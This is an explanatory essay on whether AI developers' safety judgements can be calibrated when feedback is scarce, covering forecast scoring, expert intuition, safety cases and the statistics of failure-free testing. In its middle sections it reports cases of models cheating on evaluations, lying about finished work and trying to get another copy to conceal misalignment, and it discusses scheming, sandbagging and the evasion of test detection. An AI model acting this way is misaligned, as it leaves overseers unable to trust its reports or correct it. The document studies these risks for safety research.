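# Can developers' safety judgements be calibrated when safety feedback is scarce?

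## What it means for a safety judgement to be calibrated

A safety judgement is a developer's belief about how likely a system is to cause serious harm. The developers discussed here build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially large general-purpose models that answer questions, write software and increasingly act on their users' behalf. Developers sometimes state their safety judgements as probabilities, but more often they leave them implicit. A company that releases a product, for example, has judged the risk low enough. Safety judgements are calibrated when the probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of the events to which a developer gives a 10% chance occur. Developers can find out in an afternoon whether a new model writes working code, but it is much less obvious how they could check their beliefs about its dangers.

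A 1% chance that a new model will cause serious harm in its first year of use makes sense only as a claim about a group of cases. If developers made that judgement about a hundred models, about one of the models should end up causing serious harm. One model's outcome can't settle whether the figure was right. A year without serious harm is weak support for it, because the year would probably have passed without serious harm even if the chance were 10%. Serious harm wouldn't prove the figure wrong either, because events with a 1% chance do happen about one time in a hundred. To check the figure, somebody would have to collect the hundred judgements, settle beforehand what counts as serious harm, and learn how every case turned out. Learning how the cases turned out requires feedback, meaning information about outcomes that reaches the people who made the judgements and can correct their judgements.

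### Scoring a set of forecasts

People's probability estimates are often miscalibrated. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, a survey of research on experts, Larrick and Feiler (2015) report that people who feel 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, although weather forecasters are very close to calibrated.

Calibration differs from accuracy on a single case. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on a day that stays dry was wrong about that day but may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in ten days with that forecast should stay dry. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. If one in fifty of a company's software releases causes an outage, an engineer who says "2%" before every release is calibrated but gives no help in deciding which release to hold back. The engineer lacks resolution, the ability to sort cases into groups that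 turn out differently. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, points out in its guide to checking forecasts that a forecaster can have resolution even when the probabilities are wrong. For example, a team could rank its models correctly from safest to most dangerous and still make every risk estimate ten times too low.

The usual way to score probabilities takes both qualities into account. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it, and in its present form the Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

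B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Suppose a company makes ten releases, two of which cause an outage, and three engineers each estimate the probability of an outage before every release.

| Engineer | Forecasts | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
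|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all ten | 2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2² = 1.60 | 0.160 |
| B | 40% for five, including the two that failed; 0% for the rest | 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4² + 5 × 0² = 1.20 | 0.120 |
| C | 1% for all ten | 2 × 0.99² + 8 × 0.01² = 1.96 | 0.196 |

A and B are both calibrated, but B could tell risky releases from safe ones, so B scores better. C was far too confident and scores worst.

Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, shows how to split such a score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events themselves were. The penalty is the squared gap between each forecast probability and the actual frequency of the event among forecasts with that probability, averaged over all forecasts. The uncertainty term is f × (1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event, and it equals 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three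 engineers. B's credit for resolution is 0.04, and C's penalty for miscalibration is 0.19², or about 0.036.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In his example, it rained on three of the ten days forecast. He added the errors for rain and no rain, which doubles every score. Halved to match the present form, the scores are 0.095 for the forecasts and 0.21 for someone who said 30% every day.

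Averaging can hide the errors that matter most for safety, as Kolassa's worked example shows. In eight of the 64 forecasts, the forecaster gave an event a probability of zero, and two of those eight events happened. If those two events had been accidents, this would be the most important fact in the table. Yet the total penalty for miscalibration across all 64 forecasts is only 0.012, in an overall score of 0.199.

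### One forecast of 1%

The score on a single forecast is almost no evidence of how good the forecaster is. If no harm occurs, the team that said 1% gets 0.01², or 0.0001. A rival that said 10% gets 0.01, and another that said one in a million gets practically zero, the best score of the three. If the true chance was 10%, nothing happens nine times out of ten, and each time the team that was wrong by a factor of ten gets a better score than the rival that was exactly right. More forecasts help only slowly when the event is rare. The Joint Working Group warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. For example, a forecaster who always answers "never" about something that happens once in a thousand times will score 0.001.

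Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, estimate how many forecasts it takes to tell a calibrated forecaster from one who overstates small risks. Their first forecaster states the true probability of every event, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. An evaluator would need roughly a trillion forecasts from each to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. The number is so large in part because the two methods give different forecasts for only one event in a hundred. The forecasters also face different events, so chance variation in the other outcomes hides the difference between them. If they forecast the same events, tens of thousands would be enough. No AI developer has tens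 of thousands of comparable launches, so this test would still be impractical for judging developers' calibration.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about risk estimates that are too high. People do eventually discover that an estimate was too low, but only when the harm occurs.

Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that this does not make the 1% meaningless. (She discloses that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, at the time.) People who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, but they use words such as "negligible" that readers understand very differently. Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both agree that they would be more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first would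 raise their estimate to one in a thousand, but the second would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they already expected such an attack. Observers can also track who does well on shorter-run questions.

Her first two points seem right, though they concern how clearly people state a belief rather than how well it matches reality. Her point about track records is weaker than it looks, because the record she has in mind consists largely of forecasts about the pace of AI progress, and someone may predict that very well but predict harm poorly. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser for the conclusion that nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones.

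Forecasters can support a probability without a record of scored forecasts. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones, know how frequency falls with size, and can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. A developer with a comparable theory of how AI systems come to cause harm could defend a figure of 1% in the same way. Without such a theory or a large stock of similar cases, the figure depends on the judgement of the people who give it, which raises the question of where they could have learned to judge such risks.

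### When experience makes judgement reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of confident professionals, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied the successes of people such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree about skilled intuition but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues, meaning a stable relationship between signs a person can observe and what happens next. It also needs prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

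A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander who has attended hundreds of fires has had the chance to learn those signs. A stock trader gets plenty of practice but has no valid cues to learn from, because any public information that predicted the price would already have moved it. A burning skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding is unfamiliar even to the experienced fire commander, because few commanders have ever seen one.

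An expert's confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of their judgement. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so a few consistent facts can produce a very firm belief. They also warn about "fractionated expertise", in which people are expert at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less so at spotting signs of fraud. Financial and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is late and ambiguous, and they carry the confidence they earned on short-term judgements over to long-term ones. An AI developer could be in the same position, with years of well-earned skill at making models work but relatively little practice at judging how the models will affect the world.

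Klein also finds that engineers typically resist requests for judgements outside their competence and know which colleague to refer the question to. If AI developers do the same, their stated confidence deserves some weight. But Kahneman and Klein associate this restraint with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, and it is disputed whether AI safety work has these. It is also unclear who an AI developer would refer the question to.

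Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish the setting in which a person learns from the target setting in which the person applies the lesson. The two settings match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, but differ systematically in a wicked one, where experience can mislead and a larger sample may not help. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, and so cannot learn whether the test works, however many people the company hires.

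AI developers learn how safe a model is mostly by testing it before release, but they need to judge how safe it will be when millions of strangers use it, some of them malicious. If testers never try what malicious users will try, running more tests of the same sort won't narrow the gap between testing and real use. More tests also won't help if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better than it would in real use.

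People's own actions can also distort the feedback they get. Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He examined patients' tongues with his hands as he went from bed to bed, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. In safety work, acting on a prediction can instead stop it from coming true. If a developer fears some harm and adds safeguards, and the harm does not occur, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the fear was groundless.

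Developers can also learn from disasters other than their own. Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn collectively. Somebody once ate the poisonous mushroom, others watched, and their descendants know not to eat it. This works when someone records the cases and the next case resembles them, but a new kind of technology may have few recorded cases, and the next one may not resemble them.

### Safety cases and independent review

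When experience cannot settle whether a system is safe, developers can still set out their reasoning for others to challenge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain must produce one. A safety case for an AI model might claim that customers cannot use it for a damaging cyberattack because the model refuses nearly all such requests and a monitoring system catches nearly all of the rest. If one in ten attacks gets past the refusals, and the monitor misses one in ten of those, then 1% of attacks succeed.

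Because the argument is written down, a reader can check it for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if they were true. For example, the model may have refused so reliably only because it recognised the tests. Or the disguise that fools the model may also fool the monitor, in which case the two safeguards fail together and the figure is closer to 10% than to 1%. The written argument still does not supply the missing outcomes, and a team that wants to release its model may not look very hard for defeaters.

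One proposed remedy is independent review, in which people who did not build the system, and who gain nothing from a favourable finding, examine the safety claim. Independence has several parts, and a reviewer may have only some of them. Reviewers' careers and friendships should not depend on the project. Their income should not depend on their findings, which is hard to ensure when the developer pays them and chooses whom to hire next time. They need enough access to the system and the test data to reach their own view, because reviewers who see only what the developer selected can do little more than check its calculations. They also need the power to publish, because otherwise the developer can withhold an unwelcome report and outsiders will never know that it existed.

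Even a reviewer with all of this has no more experience of AI disasters than the developer. Independence removes a motive for error, and the reviewer may have knowledge the developer lacks. Whether this makes the judgement more accurate is an empirical question.

The case against trusting developers' safety judgements, and for the usual remedy, consists of three claims, any of which could be false. One is that developers get clearer feedback on capability than on safety. But small safety failures might be frequent and instructive enough to make this difference unimportant.

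Another is that developers become too optimistic when outcomes don't correct them, and so judge the risk too low. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which people greatly overrated their own performance when they had no feedback, but did so less when they expected prompt and accurate results. A lack of feedback could also leave people too fearful, and Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high.

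The remaining claim is that independent review can correct the error. This is true only if reviewers find problems that developers missed or played down, without raising so many false alarms that people ignore them, and developers act on the findings.

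## The argument that capability gives clearer feedback than safety

Some AI safety researchers argue that knowledge of what AI systems can do will stay ahead of knowledge of what harm they will cause, because capability gives clearer feedback than safety. They point to several differences between capability tests and safety tests, some of which are smaller than they look.

Much of the debate concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment is only part of safety, since a perfectly obedient model can still help a criminal, but it is the part where feedback seems hardest to get.

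### One success and every situation

One success proves that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a test server. Safety is harder to confirm because a safety claim covers every situation the model will meet. A model that turns down a thousand requests to break into servers may still accept the next one, because the user may word it in a way that no tester thought of.

The logic is right, but it distinguishes positive findings from negative ones, not capability from safety. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, just as one working program proves that a model can code. Some of the most important capability claims are also negative. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. To prove this, METR would have had to show that no prompt, tool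 or extra training could bring out the ability, which is as open-ended as showing that no user can persuade the model to cause harm.

Customers usually want to know how often a model succeeds, and a tester can estimate that from a few hundred typical tasks. The same method can estimate how often a model refuses typical harmful requests. But that estimate is not enough when even a tiny failure rate is too high, or when people go looking for failures. A programmer whose model can't do a task will often switch to another tool, while an attacker who gets a refusal can keep rewording the request until something works. The average over typical requests is therefore a poor guide to what the attacker will find.

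### Fast results and late harms

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the usual cycle of capability research. Researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), adjust the training process and start again. The harm from a bad safety judgement can take much longer to appear. If a model writes code with a subtle security hole, the break-in may come years later, and people may never trace it back to the model.

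Many safety results arrive quickly, though. Developers can measure overnight how often a model gives instructions it should refuse to give. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheating during an ordinary capability test, and OpenAI found further incidents by monitoring the model's use inside the company. Capability also takes more work to measure as tasks get longer. To learn whether a model can do a month-long project, someone has to let it try and then judge a month's worth of work. Charlie Griffin, who also works at the AI Security Institute, grants in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that useful feedback on AI research may be sparse, but he thinks this affects alignment and capability work fairly equally.

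A harder problem is that the systems people worry about most don't exist yet. Capability researchers can make progress by improving today's models, while alignment methods tested on those models also have to work on later, more capable ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, which pose little alignment risk. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because they write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the same point about the misaligned "personas" found in models so far. Researchers could easily verify that all of them were misaligned, so dealing with them may not prepare anyone for a case where that is difficult.

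### What checks the developer's opinion

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, asks whether AI systems could take over the work of making AI systems safe. One reader commented that capability research may be easier to automate because its results can eventually be checked against something other than opinion. If a company wrongly thinks its models are getting more useful, its revenue will show the mistake. Worldwide production of chips and electricity could later provide a similar check. The reader argued that alignment can be checked only by human judgement, which may be faulty.

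Griffin gives two examples of work that is hard to judge directly but is still subject to this outside check. A good document on company culture should eventually raise profits, and the quality of a research idea eventually shows up in benchmark scores.

Revenue is a crude measure of capability because it also depends on prices, marketing and what competitors offer. Benchmarks are also cruder than they look, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR used for marking. In another, it extracted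 hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

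The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI progress. Time-horizon measurements are imprecise even when there is no dispute about cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

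In this case METR learned more from the capability test about the model's conduct than about its ability. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence that rate, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Still, the case counts against the view that capability is always easier to measure than safety.

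A weaker form of the reader's argument holds. People tend to discover a wrong capability estimate when they use the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol can manage 11-hour jobs but not 270-hour ones, customers who give it the longer jobs will get bad work back and complain. Safety also has outside checks. When a model helps a thief empty somebody's bank account, the victim finds out, whatever the developer believed about the model. But by then the thief has the money, and for worse harms a check that comes after the damage may be useless. The reader made this point too, arguing that a company can try again after a failed attempt at capability but may not be able to recover from a failure of alignment.

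### Tests that are themselves dangerous

Griffin calls some tasks "unsafe to verify". Testers often have to accept less direct feedback to get it safely. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but if it fails, the patients may already have died. Petri dish experiments are safe, but their results may not carry over to people.

Griffin compares three ways to train an AI system to be economically productive. The developer could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, of a real trading account, or of a whole company by any legal means. Each option tests economic ability more directly than the one before, but also risks more money and more legal trouble. The risk rises gradually, though, and even a reckless company that chose the last option could probably learn something from several attempts. Griffin claims only that getting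 the feedback isn't what creates the danger. The training could still be unsafe, since it might produce a misaligned system.

There may be no such gradual path for alignment. A developer can't release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people), observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. Safer substitutes are also doubtful. If a developer trains AI systems to produce alignment research that looks good to human judges, the research may still be wrong.

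The argument about unsafe tests applies fully only to harms so large that nobody would accept even one. When the harm is smaller, developers can test for faults and correct any they miss. Car makers crash test cars, and drivers can try out a new car on quiet roads. If a fault still gets through, it usually causes a number of accidents and then a recall. Similarly, a developer whose model might give bad tax advice can try it on old tax returns, release it to a few customers, and apologise and correct the fault if something goes wrong.

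Griffin names two disagreements that may decide the matter. One is about how much people can learn from today's experimental alignment work about AI systems more capable than humans. The other is about whether capabilities will grow smoothly or in jumps. A reader of Griffin's note was reassured that progress so far has been rapid but fairly continuous, with smaller gaps between successive models as companies release them more often. When the gaps are small, a method that worked on the last model is more likely to work on the next.

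Small steps help most when a fault shows up soon after the step that introduced it, and less when each step relies on the judgement made at the previous one. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people decide whether the next is safe. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous successor, the chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 5% is invented, but the plan needs a very low error rate at every step, and nobody has a record from which to estimate that rate.

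### Models that recognise a test

Crash tests are informative partly because a car can't behave differently when it is being tested. If an AI model recognises a test, it might behave differently, so good results are weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model always passes the safety test, and a dangerous one fails it eight times in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. It then fails only four times in ten, and a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. If a dangerous model always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10% however often the model passes. A developer who doesn't allow for recognition will put the chance at about 2% in all three cases.

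METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was still somewhat reassured, because the faults were fairly overt and OpenAI had noticed and reported them. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would notice more serious tendencies too. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

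METR added that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models show far fewer faults, since they may have learned to evade detection. A developer who sees detected faults fall from fifty to five can't tell from that alone whether the model has improved or has become better at hiding its faults. METR does not think ordinary testing before release can settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

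Some capability tests have the same weakness. Carlsmith notes that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, could withhold good research that it is able to do. A model could hide hacking ability in the same way. This matters less for the abilities a company sells, because the company will try hard to bring them out and customers will notice if they are missing.

Griffin has proposed a way to limit the uncertainty. Testers build a mock test and a mock deployment and ask people to tell them apart. If skilled people can't, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either, so the people's success rate serves as an upper bound on the model's. He accepts that the mock-ups might be easier or harder to tell apart than a real test and deployment. It is also hard to build mock-ups that capture all the strategies an AI system could use.

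Griffin's method doesn't easily rule out an extremely cautious schemer that misbehaves only in the 0.001% of cases that look most like real use. Testers sampling cases at random would need about 100,000 to expect to see one of these. But this strategy is hard for the model to carry out. In a single conversation, it would have to judge how confident it is that the conversation is real compared with all the others it might have, and pass up slightly less promising chances to misbehave. Griffin thinks the language models of 2026 probably couldn't do this, though he says that showing it is harder. He hopes that his method, combined with tests of whether models can carry out such strategies, could support a reasonably strong argument that a model isn't scheming, though not assurance.

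### How much alignment research has feedback

Carlsmith is more optimistic about alignment research than the argument so far would imply, because he thinks people can check much of it by experiment. He sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. The first aims to improve a clear numerical measure, and capability research is famous for having a lot of this kind of work. The second, "normal science", produces experimental results, testable predictions and mathematical proofs. In the third, "conceptual research", people have little way to evaluate the work except by thinking about it, as in philosophy or forecasting the distant future, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker.

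He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. Researchers can, for instance, run experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour and argue about the results much as biologists do. If AI systems can do this work, they can do a huge amount of it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest of alignment research, including methods for detecting scheming. Other industries will also want AI systems that do reliable science, so a lot of money should go into working out how to evaluate the systems' work.

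Carlsmith sees limits to this. Mistakes in other fields might matter less, and good methods for checking AI-produced science could arrive too late, after AI systems have greatly accelerated capability research. AI assistance may also help human evaluators only to a limited extent. He doubts that it could enable average crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory.

Another reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual work more than Carlsmith allows. The reader had looked up how quickly cells reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably reproduce both figures. But the reader believes that the shorter one measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, and that researchers wrongly assumed it left by reabsorption.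 Similarly, an alignment test might give a repeatable measurement of a model's honesty that actually reflects how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

This is still normal science by Carlsmith's definition, because an experiment could show how the chemical leaves. That seems right, but the experiment helps only once someone has thought of the alternative explanation. The reader further objects that a person can check an omission identified by an AI review of a safety analysis, but has nothing in particular to check when the review finds none. The reader had already seen this with language models, which sometimes approved an analysis without mentioning that it was confused.

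Carlsmith can answer that the same difficulty slows down capability research, and to a large extent it does. A capability team can't rule out that it has overlooked a better design either. But it can still sell the design it has, and it loses some efficiency if it missed a better one. A safety team that overlooks a way for the system to fail may find out about it from an accident. The search for defeaters in a safety case has the same problem, because a reader can confirm each doubt on the list but can't confirm that the list is complete.

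### When correct results give the wrong answer

Science has usually recovered from its oversights. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give it up. Such corrections work well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on such corrections, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

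The assessment they have in mind estimates the probability that the next AI system is scheming, based on all the available research. They argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even when every piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty. In their example, AI systems write ten papers, each giving evidence that the next system isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are treated as independent. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, the true risk is much higher.

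Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the probability that a system is scheming starts at 50%. Ten papers each report a test that an honest system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming system had a one in 1,024 chance of doing this, so the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case a scheming system passes every test, the probability is about 9%, more than ninety times as high. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at about 9%.

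A reviewer who read only one of the papers would hardly notice the problem, because a single passed test lowers the probability of scheming from 50% to 33% if the theory is certainly true, and to 35% if there is a 10% chance that it is false. Almost all of the error comes from how the assessor combines the papers. A reader of Griffin's note wondered whether people could divide up the checking of a complicated alignment method, with a famous mathematician vouching for the mathematics and engineers for the design, but "wouldn't bet the world on it". Each expert could be right about their own part while nobody examined an assumption that all the parts shared.

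Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If developers train the models on human approval, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that people don't catch. The models may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI system might name the file containing a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company reports of less subtle failures. Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples.

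Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that those failures are relatively easy to catch, and their argument is about failures that wouldn't be. They don't measure how strongly the errors in existing safety research are correlated, so the size of the problem is unknown. An assessor can also find some of the shared assumptions, for example when two papers use the same technique, and methods exist for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Breaking a large judgement into smaller, answerable questions helps less than it seems to, because somebody still has to combine the answers and work out which doubts apply to more than one of them.

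Capability research has correlated errors as well. If ten benchmarks all contain leaked answers, a company can average the scores and still confidently overestimate its model. But the company finds out when customers try the model on problems whose answers didn't leak.

### What survives of the contrast

When safety faults are frequent and visible, feedback on them is nearly as clear as feedback on capability. If a model invents legal cases or cheats on programming tasks, somebody notices, engineers change the model, and within days they can see whether the fault has become less common. Developers have plenty of practice with such faults, so their judgement of them is not obviously less reliable than their judgement of coding ability.

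Capability gives clearer feedback than safety when harms are rare, slow to appear, concealed or impossible to undo. Any one of these properties can deprive a developer of useful feedback, and the loss of control over a highly capable AI system could have all four. Capability claims have similar problems when they concern abilities that a model might hide, such as hacking, and these are the capability claims that safety judgements depend on.

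It is unclear how much developers learn about the second group of harms from dealing with the first. In its reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR assumes that a company that catches overt misbehaviour would also catch more serious misalignment. That is plausible when the same monitoring would reveal both, but much less plausible when the more serious misalignment includes trying to avoid the monitoring. Kahneman and Klein describe analysts who carried their confidence from short-term judgements over to long-term ones, which is a reason not to assume that the skill transfers. Researchers can partly test whether it does by planting hidden faults in a model and seeing whether auditors find them, but they can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of.

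## What a record without failures can show

Planted faults provide elaborate evidence, but more often a developer can say only that a model went through many trials and nothing serious happened. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and on how rare the harm is supposed to be.

Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and a failure on one trial doesn't make a failure on another more or less likely. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound:

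(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is about 1%, and supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million clean trials.

A company testing a chatbot may be able to afford three million automated trials. But if the chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means 100 failures a day. A trial can also be a model's whole first year of use rather than one conversation. To show from the record alone that a new model has at most a 1% chance of causing serious harm in its first year, developers would need about 300 comparable models that were each used for a year without causing any.

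### Miles without a death

In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are no deadlier than this. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

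Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. The last column below gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence, assuming the cars really are 20% safer.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show that cars 20% safer are safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
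| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because even cars safer than human drivers will often cause a death within that distance. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average. Cars twice as safe would have a 78% chance of causing at least one, and cars ten times as safe would still have about a one in four chance.

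Minor crashes and other precursors provide more data, but they support a claim about deaths only if we know how often they lead to deaths. A larger fleet also accumulates mileage faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks, and concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test. By then, though, the public is already exposed to the risk.

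### Two developers and a hundred trials

Two people who see the same clean record can still disagree about the risk if they started with different beliefs. A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can describe a belief about an unknown failure rate, and its mean is a/(a + b). Each failure adds 1 to a, and each clean trial adds 1 to b. A starting belief of Beta(a, b) therefore carries about as much weight as a + b trials.

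Suppose one developer's belief about how often a model does something dangerous is Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%, and another's is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. After they run 100 trials and see no failures, the first developer's belief is Beta(1, 1099) and the second's is Beta(1, 109).

Two other developers disagree about how often the model completes a programming task. One starts with a Beta(9, 1) belief about the success rate and the other with Beta(1, 9). The model succeeds in 60 of 100 trials.

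| Question | Mean before | Result | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it do something dangerous? | 0.1% and 10% | 0 failures in 100 | 1/1,100 ≈ 0.09% and 1/110 ≈ 0.9% |
| How often does it complete the task? | 90% and 10% | 60 successes in 100 | 69/110 ≈ 63% and 61/110 ≈ 55% |

The trials nearly settle the question about capability, but the developers still disagree about safety by a factor of ten, and the answer on safety depends on whose initial view was right.

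The gap between the safety estimates is smaller in percentage points, at 0.8 against about 7. Over a million uses, though, one developer expects about 900 failures and the other about 9,000. That difference hardly matters if a failure is a rude reply, but it matters a great deal if each failure helps someone break into a hospital's computers.

The two developers would disagree even more after 100 clean trials if the more optimistic one's initial belief were worth only ten trials, like her colleague's, instead of a thousand. Her belief would then be Beta(0.01, 9.99), which also has a mean of 0.1%. After 100 clean trials, her mean would be about 0.009%, a hundred times lower than her colleague's, which is the same ratio as at the start. One failure in the 100 trials would instead have brought their estimates to 0.9% and 1.8%, narrowing the gap to a factor of about two.

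The original pair's estimates do converge with enough testing. They are within a factor of two after about 1,000 trials without a failure, and within 10% after 10,000. The starting belief still largely determines the estimate only when the claimed failure rate is far below one divided by the number of trials. Safety claims about severe harms often involve rates this low.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

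Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

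If an observer starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so the observer must see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of seeing a billion more.

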